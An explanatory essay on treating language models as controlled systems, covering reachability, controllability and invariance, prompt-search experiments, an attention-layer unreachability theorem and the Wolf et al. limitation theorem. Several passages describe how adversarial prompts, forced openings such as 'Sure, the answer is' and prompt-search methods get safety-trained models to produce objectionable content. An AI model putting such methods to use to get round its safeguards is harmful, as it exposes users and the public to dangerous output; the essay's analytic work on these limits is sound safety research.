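# Which control-theoretic properties of language models matter for safety?

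## What does it mean to treat a language model as a controlled system?

Control theory studies how inputs steer a system that changes over time. Engineers use it to design autopilots and cruise control. A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token affects everything that comes after it, so generation is a process that changes over time and that outside inputs can steer. Since 2023, several groups have described it in control-theoretic terms. This approach is attractive for safety work because control theory has exact definitions for claims that people otherwise make loosely, such as that a model "stays on task" or that the right prompt "can make it say anything".

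A room with an electric heater and a thermostat is a controlled system. Its state is everything about the room that determines its future temperature, including the warmth of the walls and the air. The input is what the controller can choose, in this case whether the heater is on. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and input. The readout is the function that turns the state into the quantity of interest, in this case the thermometer reading, which may represent the room poorly if the thermometer hangs in a warm corner. A disturbance is something that changes the state but that the controller did not choose, such as an open window.

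A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning is open-loop control, because someone fixed the input in advance. A thermostat is closed-loop control, because it switches the heater according to the temperature it measures. Peet's *Lecture 1*, a set of university slides, distinguishes the two by hardware: an open-loop controller has actuation but no measurement, while a closed-loop controller also has sensors. The timer may do as well as the thermostat on an ordinary day, but it will do worse on a freezing one.

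### A system whose state is text

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, a paper they revised in 2024, gave a formal version for language models. It needs only a vocabulary V and a model P that assigns probabilities to the next token. Time runs in whole steps. The state x(t) is the string of all tokens so far, so the set of possible states is V\*, the set of strings of any length. The input u(t) is either a token or nothing. The dynamics have two cases:

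- If u(t) is a token, the next state is x(t) with u(t) appended.
- If u(t) is nothing, the next state is x(t) with a new token appended, which the software draws from P given x(t).

At each step, either the controller or the model writes one token. The readout returns the last r tokens. This scheme covers chatbots. It also covers chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, because the last r tokens can be read at a later time. To get definite trajectories from a random process, Bhargava and colleagues mostly assume greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token. They also assume that the controller can choose when to hand over to the model. This is true for whoever builds the system, but may not be for someone who uses a finished system through an interface that returns only whole replies.

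The text can serve as the state of a transformer, the usual design, even though the network has a vast number of internal activations. A transformer computes those activations from the text with fixed weights, so two runs with the same text have the same probabilities for what comes next. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) accordingly reserves "state" for the tokens and calls the activations the "mental state". Other designs need a different state. Mamba carries a hidden vector forward from token to token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) treats that vector as the state and defines controllability as the ability of input tokens to drive it from any value to any other in finite time. The usage is not settled, and *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 review of the field by Nosrati, Tepljakov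 and colleagues, uses the token string as the state in one part and the hidden activations in another.

One of the three differences Bhargava and colleagues list between their system and textbook systems is that tokens are discrete. Much of classical control relies on small changes having small effects, as when a heating engineer turns the power up by one per cent and expects a slightly warmer room, but a token can't be changed by one per cent. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *GenCtrl* when they tried to map which scores a prompt can produce. Because the possible prompts are countable, even a continuous score, such as formality, can take only countably many values, so they had to treat a value as reached when the model came within a chosen margin of it.

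The state also grows, because the string gains a token at every step, whereas a room can be described by the same few temperatures throughout. The controller and the model take turns writing, since each position in the text holds a single token from one or the other. In a room, the heater and the draught act at the same time and their effects add up. Taking turns makes one kind of control trivial, because the controller can "reach" a desired sentence by typing it. Bhargava and colleagues exclude that case and count only what the model writes afterwards.

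A few months earlier, in *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had instead defined the state as a sliding window of the last C tokens, where C is the context length, the most text the model can take in at once. Every new token pushes the oldest one out. They also model a conversation, in which the bot and the user take turns writing, one token each in the version the paper analyses.

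While a text is shorter than the window, the two descriptions agree. After that they come apart in ways that affect what one can even ask. In the sliding-window version the opening prompt has left the state after C + 1 steps. The window also has only finitely many possible contents, so a model that runs under greedy decoding, without input and without stopping, must at some point return to a window it has been in before, and from then on it repeats itself for ever. The growing string never repeats. Anyone who wants to speak of cycles there has to look at a readout, such as the last r tokens. For safety questions the window seems the better choice, because text that has dropped out of it can affect the next token only through what the model wrote while it was there. (A real chat service may do neither: some stop at the limit, and others replace the older text with a summary.)

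Cheng and colleagues use a coarser time step, a whole turn of dialogue. The input is the user's next prompt, and they call the model's latest reply the state. Strictly, the state is the whole conversation so far, since the next reply may depend on all the earlier ones. Their scheme makes the readout explicit. It can be the length of a reply, a sentiment score, or the number of cars in a generated picture. Any result about a toxicity score therefore depends on the scorer as well as the model, and a scorer that misses an insult can make a reply look less toxic than it is.

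Control is closed loop when the controller measures what the system does and adjusts its input in response, and open loop when it doesn't. A language model feeds every generated token back into its text, but this feedback happens even without a controller, so it doesn't make the control closed loop. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a designer places before a conversation, is open loop. A user who reads a reply and rephrases the question closes the loop. Nosrati and colleagues class prompting as open-loop control and activation steering, the addition of a vector to the network's internal activations, as state feedback. The second label doesn't fit their formula, in which the vector and its strength are constants chosen beforehand, so the intervention is the same whatever the model is doing. Steering is state feedback only if a controller first measures the activations and then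 sets the correction based on them.

### Some input, every start, all times

Safety questions about such a system differ mainly in whether they concern some or every starting state, some or every input, and one moment or every moment.

An output is *reachable* from a given starting state if some allowed input leads from that state to that output. The reachable set is the set of all such outputs. A tester can prove that instructions for a nerve agent are reachable by finding one prompt that produces them. Failing to find such a prompt after a month of searching proves very little, because an output is unreachable only if every allowed input fails to produce it, including the inputs nobody tried.

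A system is *controllable* on a target set if, from every starting state, some input leads to each output in the set. Papers define the term differently. Bhargava and colleagues use V\*, the set of all strings, as the target set. Cheng and colleagues let the analyst pick a smaller set, but require a single number of turns that works for all starting states. In Soatto and colleagues' first definition, the controller picks the start, and every meaningful sentence must have some opening token from which the model produces it almost surely. Their definition for conversation requires control from any state, with the last few tokens of the window as the target. A language model may therefore be controllable in one paper's sense but not in another's. Soatto and colleagues' claim that bots are controllable also rests on a postulate about how well-trained models map meanings to meanings, which they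 call "the most fragile element of our analysis".

Nobody can test whether every output string is reachable from every start, so Bhargava and colleagues weaken "every" to "most" for measurement. A model is k-ε controllable on a dataset of paired starts and outputs if, with prompts of at most k tokens, the output is unreachable in no more than a fraction ε of the pairs. The measured results on short prompts use this definition. Neither reachability nor controllability implies that anyone can find the required input in reasonable time.

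A pattern of behaviour is *stable* if every sufficiently small disturbance leaves the system close to the pattern at all later times. Often we also want the system to return to the pattern. An *attractor* is a state or cycle that nearby trajectories move towards and stay in. It is hard to define a "small" disturbance for text, because inserting "not" into an instruction changes only one token but can reverse the meaning.

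A system is *observable* if an observer can work out its state from its outputs, which means that no two different states produce the same outputs forever. A safe set contains the states that someone has declared acceptable. It is *invariant* if a system that starts anywhere in it never leaves, whatever permitted inputs others send. Invariance is the most demanding of the five properties because it must hold for every starting state in the set, every permitted input and all times, so a single step outside the set violates it.

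Random sampling can make reachability and invariance uninformative. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and Soatto and colleagues point out that at a high enough temperature, a model could in principle produce any sequence from any start. Every output is then reachable, and no interesting safe set is invariant. For this reason, Soatto and colleagues ask for outputs that the model reaches almost certainly, and Bhargava and colleagues use greedy decoding.

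### A toy model

An invented model, used here for illustration, has two tokens, a and b. At each step it outputs whichever token is more common among the last three, with no randomness. Its state is the sequence of those last three tokens, so it has eight possible states.

Starting from the window aaa, the model writes a forever if no controller intervenes. If a controller appends one b, the window becomes aab, the majority is still a, and the model writes a. The window then passes through aba and baa and returns to aaa after three steps. If the controller appends two b's instead, the window becomes abb and the model writes b forever. The minimum control length, meaning the fewest control tokens that get the model from aaa to the output b, is therefore two.

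There are two attractors, aaa and bbb, and each draws in half of the eight windows, namely those in which its letter has the majority. Three steps after the controller stops, both of its b's have left the window. The effect remains, because by then the model has filled the window with b's of its own. (A model that now and then wrote the minority letter could leave either attractor by itself.)

The majority never changes while the model is writing, so its output after the controller stops is always one letter repeated. Of the eight possible three-letter continuations, only aaa and bbb are reachable, and both are reachable from every start. The toy model is therefore controllable on the target set {aaa, bbb} but not in the sense of Bhargava and colleagues. The controller can still put the model into any state by typing any three letters, which shows that reaching every state does not guarantee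 the ability to produce every behaviour.

The position of the controller's text matters as well as its length. Suppose the controller can write only before a given aaa, as when a designer's system prompt precedes a long user message. Then no number of b's has any effect, because the window contains only the three a's.

If b stands for something harmful, we can count the four windows with at least two a's as safe. The state aaa is stable against one stray b but not against two in a row. The safe set is invariant while the model runs alone, and a run that starts from aaa also stays safe against an adversary who can write at most one token in any three. An adversary who can write every second token, like the user in the conversation that Soatto and colleagues describe, needs two turns to make the model unsafe. The adversary writes b, the model writes a, and the adversary writes b again. The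 window is then bab, and the model writes b from then on.

An observer who sees only what the model writes from now on cannot tell aaa from aab, since a's follow in both cases. The difference matters because adding one more b changes what the model writes after aab but not after aaa. Once the model has written three tokens with no outside input, the observer knows the current window exactly, though still not the one it started from. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a language model with deterministic decoding and a window of C tokens, the outputs determine the current state from step C onwards. A user who cannot see the system prompt does not have this guarantee.

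### Who holds the input

The definitions don't specify who supplies the input, and in practice at least four parties can put text into a model's context window. The designer writes the system prompt and may also change activations or how the software samples tokens. The user writes messages. A tool, such as a web browser or a terminal, returns text that nobody in the conversation wrote. An adversary may be a malicious user or someone who plants text on a page that the tool will fetch.

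*Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, the blog post accompanying the paper by Bhargava and colleagues, treats the designer as the controller and user messages and tool output as external disturbances, like the weather for a thermostat. For the user, the system prompt is part of the starting state and the message is the control. Whether the control input comes before or after the given text therefore depends largely on whose problem one is solving. In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues put the control input before the given text, where a system prompt would go.

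If a model is controllable on a set of answers, whoever supplies the input can steer the conversation into that set from any state. This helps safety when a designer steers toward acceptable answers and harms it when an adversary steers toward harmful ones. Soatto and colleagues argued that an adversary can steer a controllable bot, but that a designer can give the bot a second input, v, computed at each turn from the current window and the user's latest input, u. The adversary chooses u to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, while the designer chooses v to delay that moment and to alter harmless replies as little as possible. Engineers use the term safety filter for a controller that intervenes only near the edge of the safe set. Safety then depends on whether the designer has a response to every move by the adversary. Soatto and colleagues did not expect a computationally tractable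 solution for the models of 2023 without strong simplifying assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

### The open problems of 2023

Bhargava and colleagues ended their paper with six open problems, which they called a non-exhaustive list:

- What are the reachability and stability of a model that writes a chain of thought before it answers?
- How far can a prompt shape the whole probability distribution over outputs, beyond making one token the most likely?
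- How well does control work when computation has a price?
- How well can one language model learn to control another when that is its explicit training goal?
- Can one separate the controllable from the uncontrollable parts of a full transformer block, as their own theorem begins to do for a single attention layer?
- Can engineers combine several models, and other control modules, into a whole that stays predictable?

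Nosrati and colleagues still listed all six as open in 2026. Their list omits observability and the question of how to keep a model inside a safe set at all times, both of which a safety engineer would probably have put near the top. The second omission is a little surprising, since the paper's impact statement uses cruise control and aircraft navigation as the standard of trustworthiness to aim for, and a guarantee that holds only most of the time is of little use in an aircraft.

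## Which outputs can a short prompt reach?

Reachability is the easiest of these properties to test, and Bhargava and colleagues tested it by measuring k-ε controllability. Write R(x, k) for the set of outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach from a starting text x. For a randomly chosen pair of a start x and a target y, the condition is

Pr( y is not in R(x, k) ) ≤ ε.

With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, for example, ten tokens are enough for at least 97% of the pairs. Raising k cannot lower the score, since a prompt of at most four tokens is also a prompt of at most ten. The score is an average over the pairs the experimenter picked, so the same model can do well on one set and badly on another.

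### The Wikitext experiments

Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models from 2023, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b (the numbers are billions of parameters). None of them had safety training. Each trial used a passage of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers put a prompt in front of the passage and had the model generate one token under greedy decoding. The trial succeeded if that token was the target. An automated search looked for prompts that worked, starting with a single token and stopping at ten, and the prompts didn't have to make sense.

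The researchers chose targets in three ways. In the first experiment the target was the token that really comes next in the article, with 5,000 pairs for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. In the second it was each of the 75 tokens that the model itself rated likeliest after the passage. This used 25 passages for the smaller models and ten for Falcon-40b. The third experiment had 616 pairs and drew its targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, from the likeliest token to the least likely. Only Falcon-7b went through this one, because of the computing cost. The search found a prompt of at most ten tokens for the following shares of the pairs:

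| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| One of the 75 likeliest | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| Drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The differences between models mean little. Bhargava and colleagues warn against comparing scores across model families because vocabulary sizes differ, and they put Falcon's at 65,536 tokens and Llama's at 30,000. The second row is also based on very few passages, and a single awkward one makes up a tenth of the data for Falcon-40b.

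The differences between rows are much larger. The true next token often has a fairly high probability already, so a small increase is enough to make it the model's output. Targets from the whole ranking are mostly tokens that make no sense in context. With a vocabulary of that size, a uniform random sample of 616 targets would include, on average, fewer than one from the top 75.

### How much a token's rank matters

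In the third experiment, the targets that the search reached needed prompts of about the same length, regardless of their original rank. Some of the least likely tokens became the model's most likely output after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. In the other experiments too, a target's initial probability poorly predicted prompt length, although targets that were already likely enough never needed a long prompt.

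The comparison is limited because it covers only the targets that the search reached within ten tokens, and the search failed on more than half. If most very unlikely targets needed twenty-token prompts, they would be missing, and the few that remained would look as easy to reach as the rest. Likelihood clearly matters, since Falcon-7b's score falls from 89% to 46% when the targets come from the whole ranking. A target's rank seems to affect whether the search finds a prompt within the ten-token limit, but seems to have little relation to the length of the prompts that are found.

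The share of pairs without a working prompt falls roughly exponentially as the prompt length k grows, so each extra token removes about the same proportion of the remaining failures. For example, if three more tokens halve the failures, another three halve them again. If this pattern continued indefinitely, failures would become arbitrarily rare but never reach zero. Bhargava and colleagues ask whether the relation holds outside the range they studied. There is some reason to doubt it even within that range, because they used one search method for prompts of up to three tokens and another for longer ones, and this change may explain part of the curve's shape.

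### What a failed search leaves open

The paper at times calls the remaining targets "unreachable", but a failed search can't show that. Over Falcon's vocabulary there are about 10^48 possible prompts of ten tokens, and for each target the search tried some 26,000 of them. It chose its candidates well, which makes it far better than blind guessing, but it left nearly the whole space untouched. (One-token prompts are an exception. There the search went through the entire vocabulary, so a failure is conclusive.)

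The percentages are therefore lower bounds, which a better search could raise. The true figure for the third experiment might be 50% or 100%. Bhargava and colleagues can prove that an output is unreachable only for a single self-attention layer, one component of a transformer.

The paper's main conclusion for safety is that measures based on likelihood "cannot guarantee exclusion from the reachable set". A model might give some harmful output a probability of one in a billion under ordinary prompts, yet a strange prompt of four tokens may still make that output the most likely one. This conclusion is better supported than the reported percentages, because it needs only counterexamples and the experiments found some.

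A low probability of harmful output is still useful when nobody is trying to cause harm. Prompts then come from something like the ordinary distribution, so the probability of a harmful output under that distribution is close to what a developer should want to know. That probability is not a good guide when an adversary chooses the input.

### From one token to a whole reply

A behaviour takes more than one token, and a high score on single tokens doesn't show that any prompt can produce a longer output. A single prompt would have to make every token of that output come out in order. In the toy model of majority letters, two control tokens are enough to produce either letter, so on one-letter targets the model is k-ε controllable with k = 2 and ε = 0. On three-letter targets, chosen evenly from the eight possibilities, ε can't go below 0.75 however long the prompt, because only aaa and bbb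 are reachable.

The first few tokens of a reply can matter far more than the rest. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) discusses attacks that force only an opening, such as "Sure, the answer is", and let the model continue. The opening is harmless and carries no information, but a model that has begun this way is much more likely to supply the forbidden content, which the attacker need not know in advance. An attacker facing a model trained to refuse may therefore need little more than control over a handful of tokens.

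*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) defines a test for memorisation based on the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text word for word. If the text is longer than that prompt, it counts as memorised. In control terms, the prompt's length is the minimum control length for that output. The shortest prompt found may not be the shortest that exists, so a poor search can make a memorised text pass as not memorised.

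### Prompts that exist and prompts that someone can find

An output is reachable if some input produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for transformers of the usual design, almost regardless of training, every output of the final layer is reachable if the controller can feed in arbitrary vectors in place of tokens. They demonstrate this on GPT-2, an older model, by getting its final layer to decode into a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that can't have been in its training data. Nobody can do this through a chat window, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that the theorem doesn't apply directly to prompts made of tokens. They also prove that the property fails once the model has to read its own output back in. Even where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that an input exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to find it.

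Searching for a prompt of four or more tokens that produces a Wikitext target took about two minutes on one data-centre GPU for the 7-billion-parameter models, and four to eight minutes on four GPUs for Falcon-40b. But the search needed the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a model behind a commercial interface. It also needed the exact target text, so someone who doesn't already know a dangerous recipe can't search for a prompt that produces it word for word. This is one reason attackers target the opening words of a reply instead.

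Even if finding a prompt is intractable in the worst case, Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that this protects a system, because attackers only have to succeed in some cases. This seems right, and it puts the designer at a disadvantage. An attacker can try many harmful requests and use whichever works first, while a designer usually wants one particular behaviour in conversations that other people have started, and so can't pick the easy cases.

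### Newer models and chain of thought

As of October 2026, there appear to be no published k-ε measurements for frontier models or for models that write a chain of thought before answering. The evidence on newer models comes from research on related questions.

Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, looked for prompts that make a model's whole next-token distribution match a chosen target, a problem that Bhargava and colleagues had left open. They mostly used five-token prompts, on models from GPT-2 to Llama3-8B, and measured how close they could get to each target. Targets were easy to approximate if they put nearly all the probability on one token or spread it almost evenly over the vocabulary. Targets in between were hard, even when the search could use arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. Untrained models with random weights showed the same pattern, so pretraining doesn't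 explain it. Distributions that a language model had produced were easier to match than random ones with the same degree of spread.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare three small models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. The target was an equal probability for each of 100 randomly chosen tokens of one kind, such as nouns or verbs. All three tuned versions ended up further from the target than the originals. This is mild evidence that tuning narrows what a short prompt can do, but weak evidence about safety. No harm depends on spreading probability evenly over a hundred nouns, and tuning could make that harder while leaving a single harmful token as easy to reach as before.

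Zou and colleagues, who invented one of the search methods that Bhargava and colleagues used, applied it to safety-trained models in 2023 and found prompts that made the models produce objectionable content. So safety training had not removed those outputs from the reachable set. But a collection of successful attacks does not establish a value for ε, because nobody has fixed in advance the set of pairs on which to count failures.

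Cheng and colleagues, who did test current models, found them "seldom controllable on simple tasks". This is compatible with the 97% because their test requires control over properties of whole replies from every starting state, which is much more than control over one token from one passage.

In the Wikitext experiments, the model had to produce the target immediately, whereas chain of thought lets it reason first. A chat service shows the answer that follows the reasoning, and the set of answers reachable at that point could be larger or smaller than the set reachable immediately. If an experimenter could read the output at any moment, waiting could only enlarge the reachable set, because the immediate answer would still count.

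The set of answers a short prompt can reach could be larger when the model reasons first, because the model's own text also steers it. Ten control tokens might set off a thousand tokens of reasoning that push the model towards an answer no ten-token prompt could have produced directly. The set could also be smaller. For example, a string of nonsense in front of a sum might make the model open its answer with the wrong digit, but if it has to work through the sum first, the steps may lead it back to the right one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task, and for harmful requests it isn't obvious which to expect.

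A direct test would keep the pairs and the prompt limit fixed and compare ε with and without the reasoning. It would also have to account for the compute used in searching. The model would have to generate a full chain of thought for every candidate prompt before its answer could be checked, so the same amount of compute would test far fewer candidates. The measured reachability could then drop even if the reachable set had not shrunk.

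## Can any output be proved unreachable?

The Wikitext experiments set only lower bounds on the reachable set. Safety requires upper bounds, which are proofs that no allowed prompt produces a given output. Bhargava and colleagues proved such a bound for a single self-attention layer.

### The Self-Attention Control Theorem

A self-attention layer moves information between tokens. It takes in and returns one vector per token. To compute the output at a position, it scores every token's relevance to that position, exponentiates the scores, and uses the results as weights in an average of the tokens' "value" vectors. Two trained matrices, called query and key, produce the scores, and a third produces the values.

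Suppose the text has m imposed tokens, which the controller can't change, and k control tokens. Choose one imposed position and a target vector y\* for the layer's output there. No control tokens can produce y\* if

‖y⊥‖ > k · γ, where γ = e^α · σ_v · M_u / g.

The symbols mean the following:

- y⊥ is the off-target component. Compute the layer's output at the chosen position from the imposed text alone, and keep only the part perpendicular to y\*. The bars denote length.
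- g is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the imposed tokens, so it measures how much attention the imposed text attracts.
- α = σ_q · σ_key · M_u · M_x / √d_key is a ceiling on the score that any control token can get. A single control token therefore attracts at most e^α of attention.
- σ_q, σ_key and σ_v are the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices, that is, the most by which each can stretch a vector.
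- M_u and M_x are the lengths of the longest control vector and the longest imposed vector, and d_key is the number of entries in a key vector.

The proof splits the layer's output into a part due to the imposed text and a part due to the control tokens. Let a be the total attention that the control tokens receive. The weights in the average must sum to one, so the imposed text's part shrinks by the factor g/(g + a), and its off-target component has length g‖y⊥‖/(g + a). The control tokens' part has length at most a · σ_v · M_u/(g + a). To hit the target, the control tokens must cancel the off-target component exactly, which requires a · σ_v · M_u to be at least g‖y⊥‖. Since a can't exceed k · e^α, the target is unreachable if k · e^α · σ_v · M_u is less than g‖y⊥‖. Dividing both sides by g gives the theorem.

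### A worked example

Suppose α = 1, g = 20, σ_v · M_u = 1, and the off-target component has length 0.5. Then γ = 2.718/20, or about 0.136. Three control tokens can cancel at most 0.41, so the theorem proves the target unreachable for k up to 3. Four tokens could cancel up to 0.54, so the theorem no longer rules the target out. Four may still not be enough, because the bound assumes that every control token receives the maximum attention and points exactly opposite the off-target component.

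With α = 5 and everything else unchanged, γ is about 7.4 and the theorem certifies nothing, even for one token. No other target would help, because the output from the imposed text alone is an average of value vectors, and its length is at most 1 if the imposed vectors are no longer than the control vectors.

The exponential makes the certificate fragile. If we go back to α = 1 and double the norm of the longest control vector, α and σ_v · M_u both become 2 and γ rises to 0.74, which is too large for the certificate to hold. The formulas also imply that when the longest control vector has at least the norm of the longest imposed one, as it does if the controller can use any token in the vocabulary, the theorem can certify targets only for k smaller than m. It therefore doesn't cover a user whose message is longer than the imposed text.

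The theorem also rules out vectors rather than the words a safety engineer wants to exclude. Many different vectors lead to the same token, so a token is unreachable only if all of them are.

### From one layer to a whole transformer

The main obstacle to extending the proof appears at the second layer. The imposed tokens' vectors are fixed when they enter the first layer, but that layer mixes information from the control tokens into them. From the second layer on, g and y⊥ therefore depend on the prompt, so no part of the output is due to the imposed text alone.

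Other parts of the transformer make it harder to prove an output unreachable. A real attention layer has many heads, which compute separate averages and add the results, so one head may cancel another's off-target component. Between attention layers, each vector passes through a nonlinear network that can turn a small difference into a large one. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so a layer only has to produce the difference between the target and its input. One can carry a worst-case bound through all these operations, but the bound gets looser at every step.

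Bhargava and colleagues frame the extension in terms of controllable subspaces. For example, if a single heater warms two identical rooms equally, the controller can set their average temperature but can't affect the difference between them. In linear systems, engineers can often choose coordinates that separate what the input can move from what it can't, and the theorem's proof makes a similar separation for one attention head. Whether this generalises to blocks with residual connections and nonlinear layers is an open question. If a model had a coordinate that the input couldn't move, and some harmful output required a value that the coordinate never takes, the designer could prove that no prompt produces that output. But there is reason to doubt that a fixed set of such coordinates exists, because the effect of a control token depends on the other tokens. A coordinate that the controller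 can't move in one conversation may be movable in another.

### Free choice of vectors

By contrast, a theorem by Jiang and Haghtalab states that if each layer of a transformer normalises its input and has a residual connection, the transformer is surjective over arbitrary input vectors, meaning that every final-layer output has some input that produces it. Most modern transformers have this design.

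The proof relies on normalised vectors having bounded length. A layer of this kind computes g(x) = x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation (this g is unrelated to the attention sum above). If f is continuous, the added term can therefore never be longer than some constant M. In one dimension, g(x) is then above any target y when x is very large and below it when x is very negative. Since g is continuous, it must equal y somewhere in between. In higher dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point where it is. The map that takes x to y − f(LN(x)) sends a large enough ball into itself, and at the point it leaves in place, g(x) = y. A stack of surjective layers is also surjective. The argument works for any continuous f, so it depends little on training.

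Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that a softmax attention layer without these additions is not surjective for a sizeable share of possible weights. Some outputs that the layer cannot produce alone therefore become reachable when it is part of a transformer, so a proof that one component cannot reach an output may be of little use for the whole model. These results don't contradict the theorem of Bhargava and colleagues, who hold m of the tokens fixed, because Jiang and Haghtalab let the controller choose all of them.

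When the last token is fixed, the same boundedness limits a whole transformer. Each block changes the vector at a position by at most a constant, whatever the length or content of the rest of the prompt, so the final vector lies within some distance C of the input vector. This also explains why surjectivity fails when the model's output vector is fed back in as input, because the second output can't be further than C from the first. The limit is probably too loose to use as a safety bound, since C is the sum of the largest possible contributions of every block. Once C exceeds the length of the input vector, the ball of radius C around that vector contains vectors in every direction. In an output layer without bias terms, direction alone decides which token scores highest, so the bound then rules out no token.

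### What changes with tokens

Surjectivity requires input vectors of any direction and length, but a user who types text is limited to one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. A finite context window allows only finitely many prompts, so almost every exact vector is unreachable with text.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, with probability one over the model's random initial weights, no prompt puts the model into the same internal state as activation steering does. The result covers both random steering vectors and the usual kind, computed as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. A vector designed to match some prompt's activation at one position fails to match at the next. In experiments on three open-weight models, they found no matching prompt, either by trying to recover one from the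 steered activations or by adding many examples to the prompt.

They conclude from this that a successful steering attack is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. That is right, but the theorem isn't evidence against such a prompt either. Suppose a model writes "yes" when some activation is positive and "no" otherwise, and that the available prompts produce activations of −2, −1 and 3. Steering raises the activation from −1 to 1.5, so the model writes "yes". No prompt produces 1.5, but the prompt that produces 3 also makes the model write "yes". To elicit a token, a prompt only has to produce one of the vectors that lead to it.

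A few tokens can be proved unreachable for a complete model, because no final vector gives them the highest score. The output layer has a weight vector for each token, and the token's score is the dot product of this vector with the model's final vector. If a token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, it is a weighted average of them, and the token's score is the same average of their scores. An average can't exceed the largest of the scores being averaged, so the token never ranks first, and under greedy decoding no prompt of any length can make the model write it.

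*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) tested 143 translation models and seven language models for tokens that can never get the highest score. For most tokens, a fast search found a final vector that gives the token the highest score. For the rest, an exact method, which also handles output layers with bias terms, either found such a vector or proved that none exists. Thirteen of the translation models had tokens that can never get the highest score, and none of the language models did. The affected tokens were rare and mostly noise, so their absence would not matter to users and no safety case would depend on it.

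Tokens can be unreachable because the final vector has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, but this alone doesn't make any token unreachable. Even in two dimensions, every token can score highest for some vector if the weight vectors lie on a circle. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) treats the narrow output layer as a limit on which whole probability distributions a model can produce, but not on which token can rank first.

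A designer can exclude a token far more simply by blocking it in the software that selects tokens. This also proves that the token is unreachable, but the proof is of little use against most harms because other tokens can usually spell out the same content. It is more useful when only a few outputs are permitted, as in a system that may answer only "approve" or "refer to a person".

### The limitation theorem of Wolf and colleagues

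Most safety training makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) asked whether making it rare is enough. Their readout is a behaviour score between −1 and 1, averaged over the sentences the model might write next, so their theorem concerns a kind of behaviour rather than particular strings.

They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture: with weight w the text comes from a badly behaved component, and with weight 1 − w from a well-behaved one. They assume that w is above zero, that the bad component's average score stays below some negative value after every possible prompt, and that the two components are distinguishable. The last condition means that in text from the bad component, each further sentence is on average more probable under that component than under the good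 one, by more than β on a logarithmic scale. There is then a prompt of

n = (log(1/w) + log(1/δ) + log 4) / β

sentences that brings the whole model's average score to within δ of that negative value, or below it.

Prompting a language model amounts to conditioning its distribution on the start of a text. By Bayes' rule, a start that is typical of the bad component shifts weight to that component. With β = 5, each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly 150. After four such sentences, a component that began with a weight of one in 66 million is the more likely source of the text.

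The prompt length depends on the logarithm of w, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences at β = 5. Picking the best-scoring of a thousand sampled replies adds the same amount. A fixed opening prompt that encourages good behaviour is more effective, because under some further assumptions the length in the formula grows in proportion to the length of that opening. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have a similar effect, and the user needs more text in total.

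For models of the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With δ = 0.1, these ranges give prompts of two to seven sentences. In a test on Llama 2 13B chat, the fitted values predicted a change of behaviour after about three sentences, which is close to what happened. The pretrained model had a β about five times smaller, so Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training that makes bad behaviour rarer may also make it easier to single out. If β grows fivefold, log(1/w) must also grow fivefold to keep the required prompt as long as before.

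The weak point is the assumption that the model is a mixture in which one component stays bad after every prompt. Bayes' rule holds exactly for a language model, and any distribution can be split into two parts, but requiring one part to stay bad whatever the prompt is a strong assumption. A model might occasionally produce a bad sentence without containing a persistently bad component. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so the estimates come from stand-ins, one of them a copy that the researchers fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. Such a copy may well be easier to distinguish from the original than a true component would be. The behaviours tested were also attitudes, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, and dangerous technical answers may not follow the same pattern.

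Even so, the theorem holds without free vectors or unlimited prompts, and seven sentences fit into any current context window. Its conclusion is also consistent with the successful attacks on safety-trained models.

### Limits on the input

Taking inputs away from the controller can never enlarge the set of reachable outputs. Limiting what others may write can therefore help a designer rule outputs out, but the designer still has to prove that the outputs that matter are unreachable.

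A counting argument proves that, for any model, short prompts can't reach most long outputs. From a fixed start, under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to exactly one continuation, so there can't be more reachable continuations than prompts. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and prompts of at most ten tokens, at most about one in 10^48 of all possible twenty-token continuations is reachable. The argument doesn't identify which ones are reachable, however. Nearly all strings of twenty tokens are gibberish, and the harmful ones could all be in the small fraction that is reachable.

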